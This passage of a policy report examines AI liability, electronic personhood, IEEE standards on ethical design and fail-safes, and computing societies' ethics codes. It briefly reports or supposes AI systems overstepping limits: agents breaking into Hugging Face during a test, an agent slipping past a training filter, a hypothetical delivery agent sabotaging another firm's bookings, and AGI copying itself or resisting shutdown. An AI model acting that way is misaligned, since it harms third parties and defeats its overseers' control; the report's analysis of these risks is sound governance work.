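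The first edition proposed that creators and operators register a system's intended use, training data, algorithms, sensors and optimisation goals, among other things, so that someone can always find out who is legally responsible for it. For AI in legal work, designers would also record which components they built and which they acquired, operators would document that they had followed the requirements, and both would keep records of tests and important decisions.

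Such a register would help a court identify the defendant, but would help less in establishing the cause of the harm. The training data and optimisation goal of a large language model do not explain why an agent built on it sent a particular message. A log of the agent's instructions, messages and actions would be more useful, preferably stored on a computer that the agent cannot alter.

Records also don't help a person who isn't allowed to see them. The committee's example was Eric Loomis, whom police in Wisconsin arrested in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge gave him six years in prison, relying partly on a high-risk score from Compas, a commercial program with secret code. Loomis argued that he could not test the program's scientific validity without the code. The state's supreme court ruled against him, reasoning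 that it was enough for him to know the program's inputs and output and have access to studies of its accuracy.

The law chapter recommended that governments protect people who report that an AI system is not designed as claimed or not operated as intended. This went further than the AGI chapter, which recommended only that institutions "encourage" staff to speak. But the law chapter's recommendation covers only AI in legal systems, so it would not have protected an AI laboratory employee who was worried about a training run.

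### Expertise in government and an international review body

According to the policy chapter, companies and academics agree that governments lack the technical expertise to govern AI. The chapter recommends fellowships that place technologists in political offices, placements for officials at technology policy organisations, exchanges of good practice between countries, and technical and ethical education from primary school onwards. The other proposals depend on this expertise, because regulators gain little from requiring audit trails they cannot interpret.

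The chapter does not discuss conflicts of interest. The people best qualified to advise a government on the most capable systems often come from the few companies that build them, and many will expect to return. A permanent public institute with its own staff reduces that problem. Britain set one up in 2023 to test advanced models, although it can examine a model before release only if the company cooperates.

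The committee on research and design methods made the most ambitious proposal for oversight. Its 2016 chapter listed the lack of an independent review organisation as a problem and proposed an internationally coordinated body to check products against ethical criteria, a proposal that Version 2 kept.

The proposal does not specify which criteria the body would apply, who would appoint and pay its staff, whether companies would have to submit their products, or what would happen to a product that failed. The body could therefore be anything from an international publisher of product reviews to an inspectorate with the power to take products off the market. It is also unclear how large a change to a product would require a new check, which matters a great deal for software that developers update every few weeks.

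### The dispute over electronic personality

Legal personhood is the status of holding rights and duties in law. The IEEE committee considered its essential feature to be the ability to sue and be sued, which lets a legal person make binding agreements, enforce rights and answer for violating the rights of others. Companies already have this status, so machines would not be the first non-humans to hold it.

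The European Parliament brought the idea into mainstream politics. In February 2017 it passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics by 396 votes to 123. The resolution asked the European Commission to study several solutions, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These robots would be "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The concern was that if a robot that learns and acts on its own caused harm, the victim might be unable to trace it to any particular person's mistake. But the Parliament said that, for the time being, a human and not a robot had to be held responsible.

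More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics replied in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They denied that liability would be impossible to prove, and thought that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that giving robots the legal status of natural persons would give them human rights such as dignity and citizenship. Treating robots like companies would not work, they said, because people represent and direct a company, and a trust would still need a human trustee.

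The point about companies is the strongest of these. A court can fine a company that does wrong, and the loss falls on shareholders and managers who can change how the company behaves. An AI system with no money and no stake in keeping any has nothing to lose in a lawsuit. Supporters of electronic personality could reply that the law can require the system to hold funds, but someone else would have to supply those funds.

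The IEEE committee also advised against personhood. It thought the technology had not developed far enough to make personhood legally or morally appropriate, so granting it would be unwise "at this time" even if it had no bad effects. It also warned that people who create or operate AI systems could abuse the status, as shareholders have abused companies, and that the safety incentive in the hammer example would weaken. The committee added that if the EU adopted personhood for all its members, no single country could try the idea first.

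The Commission never adopted electronic personality, and an expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that such a status was unnecessary. The Parliament took the same view in an October 2020 resolution and proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems.

### State laws and recent scholarship

Several American states have since ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho's 2022 law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. A more detailed bill, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, prevent them from marrying, owning property or serving as company officers, and place responsibility for harm on people.

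Denying AI personhood does not settle who pays for the damage an AI system does. A California law in force since January 2026 comes closer to settling it, without mentioning personhood. The law prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

A ban on legal personhood for AI may also fail to stop software from running a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern, whose work the IEEE committee listed as further reading, argued that a person could set up an American limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a piece of software's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member. The software would then run a company that is itself a legal person. The committee recommended that governments look for such loopholes and amend their laws where appropriate. Idaho's statute does not close this one,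 because the arrangement does not require the state to recognise the software as a person.

Legal scholars have meanwhile made a new argument for rights, specifically about AGI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider an AGI whose goals conflict with people's. If people can switch it off or alter it at will, it has reason to act against them first, and people who expect this have reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems rights to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for damage. Both sides could then benefit from peaceful trade, and would lose those benefits by fighting. In a 2025 sequel, *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they added an economic case for the same rights.

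In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them any rights, and that developers should design agents to obey the law. This removes one of the main reasons for granting AI systems legal personhood, which is to make rules apply to the systems themselves. It does not solve the problem of compensation, because an agent without property still cannot pay damages.

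The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino raised another objection to rights in *Illusions of AI Consciousness* (2025). They warned against treating AI systems as conscious beings with a claim to survival, because people might then find it harder to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein would answer that the threat of shutdown is part of what makes an AGI dangerous. Both pairs assume that the system acts to preserve itself, but they disagree about whether people could still count on winning a conflict with it.

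### One loss under different rules

Suppose a furniture retailer rents an AI agent to manage its deliveries and tells it to clear a backlog at a container port. The agent discovers that the port's booking system lets any customer change other customers' bookings, and moves a fruit importer's refrigerated containers to the back of the queue. The fruit rots, causing a $400,000 loss. Nobody told the agent to change other companies' bookings, and neither the retailer nor the developer foresaw that it would.

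If the law treats the agent as ordinary property, the importer can sue the retailer and the developer but will normally have to show that one of them was careless, for instance that the retailer gave the agent more access than it needed. If both took reasonable precautions against the risks they could foresee, the claim fails and the importer bears the whole loss. The California law would not necessarily prevent this, because a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

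Under strict liability, the importer has to prove that the agent caused the loss, but not that anybody was careless. If the statute makes the operator liable, as the European Parliament proposed in 2020, the retailer or its insurer pays $400,000. A statute could instead make the developer liable, who would recover the cost through higher prices. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, covers software and does not require proof of carelessness. However, the claimant must show a defect and be an individual, so a fruit company could not use it.

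If the agent is a legal person, the importer can sue it. If the agent has $25,000, the importer collects that and loses the remaining $375,000, unless the law also allows a claim against the retailer or the developer. Either would argue that it isn't responsible because the agent made the decision independently. A legislature could prevent this loss by requiring insurance for every agent, so that the insurer pays in full. But the retailer or the developer would have to buy the policy, so they would bear the cost, as they would under strict liability.

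The last row of the table shows the payment scheme from the 2016 draft, with an invented award.

| Rule | What the importer must show | Who pays | What the importer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, with liability for carelessness | Loss, cause and somebody's carelessness | The careless party, if there is one | $400,000 or nothing |
| Strict liability | Loss and cause | The operator or developer named in the statute, or an insurer | $400,000 |
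| Personhood without insurance | Loss and the agent's wrongful act | The agent | $25,000 |
| Personhood with compulsory insurance | Loss and the agent's wrongful act | An insurer, from premiums paid by the operator or developer | $400,000 |
| Payment scheme | Loss and reasonable proof that AI caused it | The scheme | Perhaps $250,000, but quickly |

Legal personhood for AI would therefore either leave the victim worse off than strict liability does or produce the same result with an extra defendant. An argument for personhood would have to rest on something other than compensating victims, as Salib and Goldstein's does.

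### Whether the proposals hold for AGI

AGI strengthens the case for holding humans liable, but it makes property law combined with negligence a worse way to do so. The more tasks a system can do, the fewer of its actions people will foresee, and the more often victims will find that nobody was negligent. That favours strict liability. However, strict liability works only if the defendant can pay, and an AGI could cause losses greater than the assets of any company or insurer. An AGI could also copy itself to computers its owner does not control, leaving the owner liable for a system the owner could not stop.

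A list of decisions reserved for people would matter more as systems became able to take over more of them. It would also become easier to evade without formally breaking it. If officials base every decision on an AGI's analysis that they cannot check, the system in effect makes those decisions, even though a person still signs each one.

The committee expected its advice on personhood to need revision, and thought governments might reconsider it if AI systems became conscious or if legal systems stopped treating human rights and dignity as their guiding principle. It reasoned that if people could control and predict AI easily and reliably, granting personhood to machines would be no more dangerous than granting it to companies. The arrival of AGI would not in itself meet any of these conditions. A system could match people at intellectual work without being conscious, and it would probably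 be harder to predict than the systems of 2019.

Salib and Goldstein start from the opposite situation, in which control has failed or is about to fail. Their proposal depends on the AGI valuing what courts can protect more than what it could take by force. That is plausible for a system of roughly human ability that needs people's cooperation, but much less so for a superintelligence, which might not need anything people could withhold.

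Compensation cannot remedy a permanent loss of human control over a system. Of the legal proposals in the three versions, the 2016 suggestion of official testing and approval best suits that danger, because it would take effect before the harm. But the committee tied it to a product's "market launch", so, like the review body, it would not cover an AGI that a developer kept for internal use.

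## IEEE standards on ethical design and on safeguards for AI models

A company cannot conform to *Ethically Aligned Design* because nobody has defined what conformance requires. IEEE's standards association defines such requirements in numbered standards. Two of its published standards are relevant to the AGI chapter's concerns: IEEE 7000, on ethical design, and IEEE 7009, on fail-safe mechanisms. Several projects might produce more. IEEE's catalogue of AI work lists projects and standards together, so they are easy to confuse. A "P" before the number marks a project, so P3395 is a project and not a standard.

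### From project to standard

A standard begins when volunteers ask the IEEE standards board to authorise a project with a given title and scope. The board usually decides before any text exists, so its authorisation covers only the topic. If the board agrees, a working group forms and writes a draft. The authorisation normally lapses after four years unless the board extends it.

When the draft is ready, a separate balloting group votes on it. IEEE's rules require 75 percent of that group to return a ballot and 75 percent of the yes and no votes to be in favour. Balloters can also send comments, which the working group must answer. A review committee then recommends a numbered draft to the board, and the text becomes a standard only when the board approves it. In January 2025, for example, the committee recommended approval of draft 6 of a document on storing energy in used car batteries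 (IEEE, 2025).

A published standard stays active for up to ten years, though a ballot can withdraw it sooner. If nobody revises it in that time, IEEE administratively makes it inactive.

IEEE 7000 took five years from authorisation to approval. The board authorised the project in June 2016, six months before the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* came out, so the standard did not grow out of that report, although both came from the same IEEE initiative on ethics. The working group had a draft in 2018 and tested it in case studies. According to Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, the group then answered more than a thousand comments from three ballots, and the board approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021.

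ISO and IEC adopted the standard in 2022 through a fast-track procedure. Their edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022), lists the 77 members of the balloting group. Eighteen of them were also in the 43-member working group, so these drafters could vote on their own text but were too few to pass it alone.

IEEE's procedure mainly tests for agreement. IEEE runs the process but does not check whether a standard's contents are accurate or its judgments sound. It calls the use of its standards "wholly voluntary".

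### What IEEE 7000 requires of a design team

To conform to IEEE 7000, a team must follow every provision that uses "shall". Most of these provisions belong to five processes. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) mention a care robot for a nursing home as a suitable product. That robot can illustrate the processes, though the details here are invented.

The team first writes a concept of operations, which describes broadly how and where the robot will work. It studies whether the idea is feasible and makes a first list of the values and harms at stake. For example, the robot might patrol bedrooms at night and alert a nurse if a resident falls.

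Next the team asks a wide range of stakeholders, such as residents, families and nurses, what they expect from the robot. It prompts them with three ethical theories: utilitarianism, which considers good and bad consequences; virtue ethics, which considers the effect on people's character; and duty ethics, which considers obligations. The team can add other theories that suit the local culture. A resident might object to a camera in her bedroom, and a nurse might worry about becoming less attentive. The company's top management then ranks the values, and the team checks the ranking against the law and international ethical guidelines.

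The third process turns the ranked values into requirements. If privacy ranks high, one requirement might be that nobody can watch a resident who has not fallen. In the fourth process, the team looks for risks to each value and chooses controls, which may be technical features or company policies. The team might replace the camera with a depth sensor and forbid staff to switch on remote viewing without an alert. The fifth process, transparency management, governs what the team tells stakeholders about this work.

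The documents from these processes should let an inspector trace the choice of a depth sensor for the robot back through a risk and a requirement to the resident's objection. That is more useful than a company's assurance that it takes privacy seriously.

The chain does not show that the choices were right. IEEE 7000 does not prescribe what is ethical, and it states that following it cannot guarantee an ethical system. Another team could rank safety above privacy, keep the camera, and conform equally well. The standard also leaves the details of safety and security to other standards and does not examine the ethics of fundamental research.

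The standard's worst limitation for AGI is that it works best when the designers know where people will use the system. It lists a chatbot for medical advice as a good candidate and warns that it is less usable for generic products such as a multipurpose computer chip. A general model is a very generic product, so the warning applies to it too. A company could conform by applying the standard to the medical chatbot, even if no one had applied it to the underlying model. A two-page annex covers control over AI systems, but it is labelled "informative", which means it contains no requirements.

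### IEEE 7009 and systems that fail

IEEE 7009 is closer to the AGI chapter's technical advice. It sets out methods and tools for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A simple fail-safe would stop a delivery robot at the kerb if its cameras failed. The board authorised the project in June 2017 and approved the standard in May 2024. IEEE (2024) published it that July, and it remains active.

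An earlier scope of the project, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, included a way to test systems, grade their fail-safety "on a scale from weak to strong" and certify the result. The final scope leaves this out. A common scale would have let regulators require a minimum score and buyers compare products. The standard still gives regulators a basis for fail-safe design, but its scope does not require it to include a grade they could write into a rule.

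Wallace, the working group's chair, explained in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* that the group drew partly on published research. The group released that material as the *7009X Evidence Base* (2024) and is using it again for an extension. The evidence for very general systems is bound to be thinner than for vehicles or factory robots, because engineers have had much less time to watch general systems fail.

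In November 2024 the board authorised a related project, P7009.1, which IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* describes as defining capabilities that support intervention when a system behaves anomalously during operation. ISO/IEC has already published a specification on handing control from a system to a person, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024).

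### P3395 and the missing rogue AI

The IEEE project closest to the AGI chapter is P3395, *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, which the board authorised on 21 September 2023. Its stated scope is risks "such as malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's". The standard would define terms and set out a strategy for reducing risks from AI models' behaviour.

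These four risks match the headings of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues had published three months earlier. Its section on rogue AIs covers the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than people. Readers who knew the paper would expect P3395 to deal with AGI and superintelligence.

The working group first met on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In October 2024 ten of its contributors, including its chair, the cosmologist Marina Cortês, issued a white paper, *AI Horizon Scanning* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that they saw no threat to human existence from AGI, and that the group's work "will not involve risk stemming from Artificial General Intelligence". They wanted to concentrate instead on narrow AI in critical infrastructure.

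Their main example was the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world. The software had such deep access that the update was very hard to reverse. They feared that AI components could create similar single points of failure in power, transport or finance, and recommended designing systems without them. This is good advice, and it would also apply to AGI, because an AGI that ran a power grid through a connection its operators could not cut would be a single point of failure.

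The paper's case for excluding AGI is much weaker. The body of the paper says that some of its authors, as physicists, think AGI poses no *immediate* risk. The conclusion goes further, saying that AGI poses no threat to human existence at all, and excludes it "in whatever instantiation". The paper also compares fears about AI with the fear in the 1930s that radio would end democracy. But people worry about AGI because it could pursue goals, which a radio cannot do.

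They also cited the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest built on puzzles that people find easy and AI finds hard, who claimed at the time that progress towards AGI had stalled. Progress since then has plainly not stalled. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best AI score on its newest test at 0.50 percent when the test came out in March 2026. By September the score was 62.7 percent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

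According to its disclaimer, the white paper is not an IEEE standard and represents only its authors' views. Only the standards board can change an authorised scope, and in April 2026 the official scope still included rogue AIs. The white paper and the scope could be reconciled, because an AI agent can go rogue without being an AGI, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did. If the group took that view, it could write useful rules for today's agents without settling whether AGI is dangerous.

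P3395 was still an active project in the April listing, and the board had approved no standard from the group, so developers have no P3395 standard to conform to and regulators have none to cite. The IEEE Computer Society's Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee, which oversees the project, leaves it out of its selection of top standards and projects.

### P3396, P3514 and the search for a threshold

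The board authorised P3396, a recommended practice, on the same day as P3395. IEEE describes it as a framework for defining and evaluating AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility throughout an application's life, including the effects on human decisions. P3396 was still in development in November 2025.

In March 2025 the chairs of P3395, P3396 and their parent committee published a paper on the approach with two colleagues. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Artificial Intelligence Automates Content Creation and Decision Support, But Risks Loom Large* summarised it. The paper separates process risks, which arise while people develop or operate a system, from outcome risks, which come from its outputs, and recommends that governance put outcome risks first. That priority suits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice better than it suits the AGI chapter, which is mostly about what can go wrong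 in the laboratory. An agent slipping past an internet filter during training, as OpenAI's did in September 2026, would be a process risk.

P3514, IEEE's unfinished project on levels of AI capability, could in principle supply the measurable threshold that rules on AGI lack. For example, a law could require any system that reaches level 4 in at least three settings to go before an outside review board. An auditor could check whether a system meets that threshold without deciding what counts as AGI.

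Someone would first have to decide how to combine results from P3514's separate settings, such as mobile phones and robots, into a judgement of generality. The tests might also be out of date by the time the standard is approved. IEEE 7009 took nearly seven years from authorisation to approval, while the ARC Prize's newest test went from almost impossible to mostly solved in six months. The working group could avoid this by standardising how evaluators choose and replace benchmarks instead of specifying the benchmarks themselves.

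A capability level would also be a poor measure of control, because a system that scores very highly might do only what its operators ask, while a weaker one might ignore them. As a recommended practice, P3514 could at most classify a system, and any duty based on that classification would have to come from a law, a contract or another standard.

Other IEEE projects take on smaller pieces of the problem:

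- P3462, authorised in March 2024, applies safety by design to generative models, but IEEE limits it to preventing child sexual abuse.
- P3953, authorised in February 2026, concerns the safe and reliable deployment of conversational products built on large language models. IEEE excludes users' criminal purposes, such as cyberattacks and weapons, from its scope.
- P7014.1 covers general-purpose AI by name, though only where a system imitates empathy. It appears in the list of IEEE's *Society for Social Implications of Technology Standards Committee*.
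- P7999, in the same list, concerns ethics oversight within organisations that use AI. Two companion projects would cover the qualifications of individuals and the certification of organisations.

### Four recommendations, ten years later

In October 2026, a company building an AGI might look for standards it can cite to show that it follows the 2016 chapter.

| Recommendation in the AGI chapter | Published text | Authorised project |
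|---|---|---|
| Safety by design, with outside restrictions as fail-safes | IEEE 7009, for the fail-safes only | P7009.1, for intervention |
| Corrigible systems | ISO/IEC TS 8200, for the handover of control | P7009.1, in part |
| Review boards | None from IEEE | P7999 |
| Triggers for special reviews, fixed in advance | None from IEEE | None of those above |

For safety by design, the company could use IEEE 7009 to build and document its fail-safes. But the committee wanted fail-safes as a backup for a system that would behave well without them, and no IEEE standard explains how to build such a system. Such a standard would be hard to write, since standards usually record methods that already work.

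For corrigibility, the company could follow the ISO/IEC specification and show that an operator can observe the system's state and take over from it. The specification lists four areas, including the cost of a handover and uncertainty during it. None of them covers the committee's main worry, a system with a reason to prevent the handover.

The company can cite only a project, P7999, for its review board. The project could fill some of the gaps in the chapter, particularly on who is qualified to sit on a board and whether an outsider can certify the arrangement. Until the standards board approves a text, the company is free to give its review board any powers or none.

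The triggers have fared worst. If P3514 succeeds, a company could state its forecast as a capability level and call in the board if the system exceeded that level. A standard would still have to require this, and P7999 would be the natural place for the requirement.

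## Codes of ethics and position statements of computing societies

Technical standards are mostly written for organisations, but an engineer inside a company may be the first to know that a system is dangerous. Computing societies have codes of ethics for such engineers, and some societies can punish individuals who ignore them. The societies also publish statements on AI that are written for governments and concern whole industries.

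### What the ACM Code requires

The council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted the society's current code of ethics on 22 June 2018, replacing a version from 1992. In the years before the revision, the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, reported that many of the questions reaching the ACM's ethics committee were about AI, machine learning and robotics. The code requires every member to commit to ethical conduct, and is also meant to guide students, teachers and anyone else who uses computing in a way that matters to other people (ACM, 2018).

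The ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct never mentions AGI. Its closest provision is principle 2.5, under which professionals should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce risks in machine learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess the risks frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. They must also report anything that might lead to major risk.

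ACM says that a system whose risks cannot be reliably predicted should be reassessed frequently or not deployed. This would apply to every general model, because customers keep finding new uses for these models and hardly anyone can reliably predict the risks. But ACM does not define "frequent", so a company could call an annual review frequent. The condition also concerns systems in use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test, so a developer could argue that nobody had deployed them.

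Principle 1.2 partly fills that gap. It obliges professionals to report any sign of a risk that might cause harm, whatever stage the system has reached. If their leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", but only after careful assessment, because a mistaken report can also do harm. Principle 1.7 lets professionals disclose confidential information that is evidence of a breach of the law, of an organisation's rules or of the Code, but only to "appropriate authorities". The AGI chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design* proposed that worried staff be able to tell the wider research community. An ACM member with confidential evidence could tell only an authority, and many countries have none responsible for receiving such reports.

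Principle 3.7 concerns systems that become part of society's infrastructure. Leaders of the organisations behind these systems must monitor how much other people depend on them, and accept that their responsibilities change as that dependence grows. Where no appropriate standard of care exists, professionals have a duty to ensure that somebody develops one. In a note on the drafting, Communications of the ACM described this principle as calling for deeper analysis of emergent systems such as machine learning, although the adopted wording does not mention machine learning. The principle suits a general model well, because hospitals, banks and ministries might each start using the same model for small tasks, and it could become infrastructure without anyone having decided that it should.

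ACM says that its Code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" and that readers should weigh its principles together. This is reasonable, since the principles can conflict, but it makes a breach hard to prove. A manager who releases a risky system can point to the people it will help and say that she weighed the principles differently.

### A complaint from start to finish

Suppose an ACM member in charge of releasing an AI agent hears from her testers that they cannot predict what it will do with access to customers' email. She releases it anyway, with no plan to reassess the risks, and a colleague complains to ACM that she has broken principle 2.5 of its code of ethics.

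Under the enforcement procedure ACM used in 2022, the colleague normally has 180 days to complain and must name the principle the manager allegedly violated. The chair of the Committee on Professional Ethics, which judges such complaints for ACM, decides whether to take the case. The chair can offer the manager a remedy at once or open an inquiry, which ACM tries to finish within six months. If the chair then finds a violation, the recommended penalty can be a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or from some or all ACM publications, suspension, or expulsion.

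If the manager disagrees, she can have a hearing before the ACM Council or, if ACM offers it and she accepts, before three Council members picked at random. The full Council must find that she more likely than not broke the Code, and that the violation shows a lack of integrity or gives other reasonable cause for action. It then chooses the penalty. Each decision needs the votes of three quarters of all Council members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote in her favor. She has 30 days to appeal. In 2022 ACM's president decided appeals alone, but ACM has since given the task to a committee, which aims to decide within 60 days.

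A contested case could easily take ten months, by which time the company may well have replaced the agent.

ACM may decline or postpone a complaint when the same conduct is the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation. This is sensible, because a court can compel testimony and ACM cannot. But any serious AI accident is likely to lead to a lawsuit or investigation, so ACM is most likely to leave the worst cases to others. ACM also expects everyone involved to keep the proceedings confidential, and a complainant who discusses them may be violating the Code. ACM forbids retaliation against people who complain in good faith, but cannot enforce this against their employers.

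People rarely use the procedure. According to Communications of the ACM, the society has received 5 to 10 complaints a year under the Code since 2018, of which only 2 to 5 were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. It receives about 100 complaints a year about its publications, including complaints of plagiarism. ACM has roughly 100,000 members, so it is more likely that few people think of the Code as something to enforce than that members behave extremely well.

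ACM generally discloses the outcome of a case only to those who need to know, so outsiders have no easy way to find out whether it has ever disciplined anyone over an AI system. In 2023 it consulted members on a draft policy that would have let it inform an offender's employer in more serious cases, and a law firm warned of a "significant" risk of a defamation claim.

### A code that AI itself must follow

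Unlike ACM, Japan's society of AI researchers (JSAI) wrote a rule for AI itself. Under the last of the nine articles in *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017), an AI that is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society" must follow the other eight in the same way as JSAI's members do. According to JSAI's *The Ethics Committee*, JSAI's ethics committee drafted the text in 2016, discussed it with members at the annual meeting that June and revised it in December. The board approved it the next year.

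JSAI does not mention AGI, but a system that could plausibly join society would have to be far more general than anything that existed in 2017. An AI system cannot promise to obey a code, and JSAI could not expel it for disobedience, so the article makes most sense as a duty on the people who build such systems to make them behave as a conscientious researcher would. Article 5 supports this reading because it has members acknowledge their responsibility for keeping AI under control.

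Even as a design goal, Article 9 leads to strange results. Article 7 requires members who identify a potential danger to warn all of society effectively. An AI that obeyed it might publish evidence of its own operator's dangerous project, against the operator's orders, and would then hardly be under control in the sense of Article 5. Article 8 tells members always to strive for self-improvement, which for a person means taking courses and reading papers, but rapid self-improvement in an AI system is one of the events that the AGI chapter proposed as triggers for a special review.

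A general system also does the work of several professions, and their ethics differ. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, point out that the same model now translates, advises patients and does legal work, while most guidance assumes a single set of values. A lawyer, for example, owes a client some partisanship, whereas Article 4 of the Japanese guidelines requires members always to be fair. Asscher and Musolesi propose testing models on series of slightly different scenarios to find out which duties take priority when professional and general ones conflict. Judging whether a system complied with JSAI's article would require a similar test.

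The JSAI guidelines are firmly worded for human members but state no penalty or complaint procedure. They also say that people who discover and report misuse of AI shall suffer no loss. This protection is more generous than any in the ACM Code, but JSAI cannot make employers honour it.

### Expulsion, licences and the case for registration

Expulsion from ACM does not end a software developer's right to practise, as being struck off does for a doctor, because most countries do not license software developers. SIGCHI, ACM's group for research on how people use computers, has listed lesser possible sanctions, including loss of a senior membership grade, ineligibility for awards and bans from events, some of them for life. These could badly damage an academic in that field but matter less to an engineer at an AI company, partly because ACM does not run the leading machine learning conferences,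 NeurIPS and ICML.

The lack of a licence has historical as well as technical causes. *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022) traces it to the early days of American engineering, when the electrical and telephone industries obtained an exemption from the rule that engineers must hold a professional licence. Müller suggests this may have had a far-reaching effect on computer science, which usually does not regard itself as a branch of engineering or as bound by engineers' ethos.

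In 2023 BCS, the British computing society, argued that people in high-stakes technology roles, particularly in AI, should be registered professionals who meet independent standards of competence, ethics and accountability. It already awards chartered status to IT professionals who apply for it. Registration would work as it does in medicine and accountancy, where the public relies on a register because it cannot judge the work itself. It could also make it easier for engineers to refuse a manager's order, since they could say that they risked losing their registration, rather than only that they felt uneasy. This would depend on employers being required to hire registered professionals.

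That condition is the proposal's weakest point. If registration is voluntary, being struck off the register is no worse than being expelled from ACM. If it is compulsory, the law has to define which jobs count as high-stakes, and a company can move those jobs to a country without a register.

ACM raised a different objection in 1999, when its council opposed licensing software engineers as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. A licensing exam needs an agreed body of knowledge. American states offered a professional engineering exam in software from 2013 to 2019, but it attracted only 81 candidates. The objection is stronger for AGI than for ordinary software, because examiners could ask how to test a payroll system, but no one yet knows how to make a superhuman system corrigible. Examiners could still test for conduct, such as whether a candidate knows when to report a failed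 shutdown test, and that may be the better use of a register in this field.

Registration is also aimed at individual professionals, but executives make the decisions that matter most for AGI. An engineer can refuse to switch off a monitoring system but does not decide when a model goes on sale or how much computing power goes into the next one. A register that left out the chief executive would miss the person with the most influence over both decisions. BCS also has a financial interest in registration, since it would probably run the register and collect the fees, although this does not make its argument wrong.

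### Whether reading a code changes decisions

A code without penalties might still do some good if people who read it made better decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

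Participants were asked to imagine starting work as lead developer at an invented company. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM Code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas in random order, choosing one of two actions or answering that they were unsure. The dilemmas came from an online forum for programmers, an older study of business students, and two scandals, one of them Dieselgate, in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to emit less pollution during official tests than on the road.

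The Code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the Code were willing to build test-evading software like Volkswagen's, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. The result did not change when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the full Code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the page.

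The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of the Code. The widest gap between the two groups of professionals came on a dilemma about intellectual property, where 71 percent of those who had seen the Code chose one of the actions, compared with 50 percent of those who had not. Even this gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for making 11 comparisons.

The comparison group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore measured the Code's effect beyond that of a general reminder to behave well, which may be smaller than its effect without any reminder. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded only what people said they would do, and that real decisions rarely have only two options. None of the dilemmas was about a dangerous AI system.

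Other research has had mixed results. The experiment was a variation on a 1998 study by Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard, which found no effect among business students. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which a code was associated with fewer unethical choices. The experiment provides no evidence that ACM's code works, but it would be wrong to conclude that codes never do.

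Two incidental findings may be more useful than the main one. Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew before the study that ACM had a code of ethics, and a code cannot guide people who have never heard of it. None of the 19 students who recognised Dieselgate in the dilemma was willing to write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 were. That comparison was a follow-up to the main test, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but it suggests that engineers may learn more from a well-known disaster than from a list of principles. Teachers could draw on the AI industry's many incidents of 2026.

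According to NC State (2018), Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, still thought it admirable for ACM to keep its code up to date. He said the open question was what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

### Advice to governments

The board of IEEE-USA, the unit that represents IEEE's nearly 150,000 American members, adopted the position statement *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* on 17 November 2023. The statement represents the views of IEEE-USA, not IEEE as a whole. It is addressed throughout to the United States government and covers investment, training and immigration as well as risk.

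Several of IEEE-USA's recommendations would apply to a general AI system. It wants any system likely to harm individuals or society to be vetted "regardless of its use context", which avoids IEEE 7000's difficulty with generic products. It also wants legislation that holds designers, developers and deployers accountable for harm and denies them immunity. It calls for audits of automated decision systems and clear rules on whether outsiders may reverse engineer and test a company's AI.

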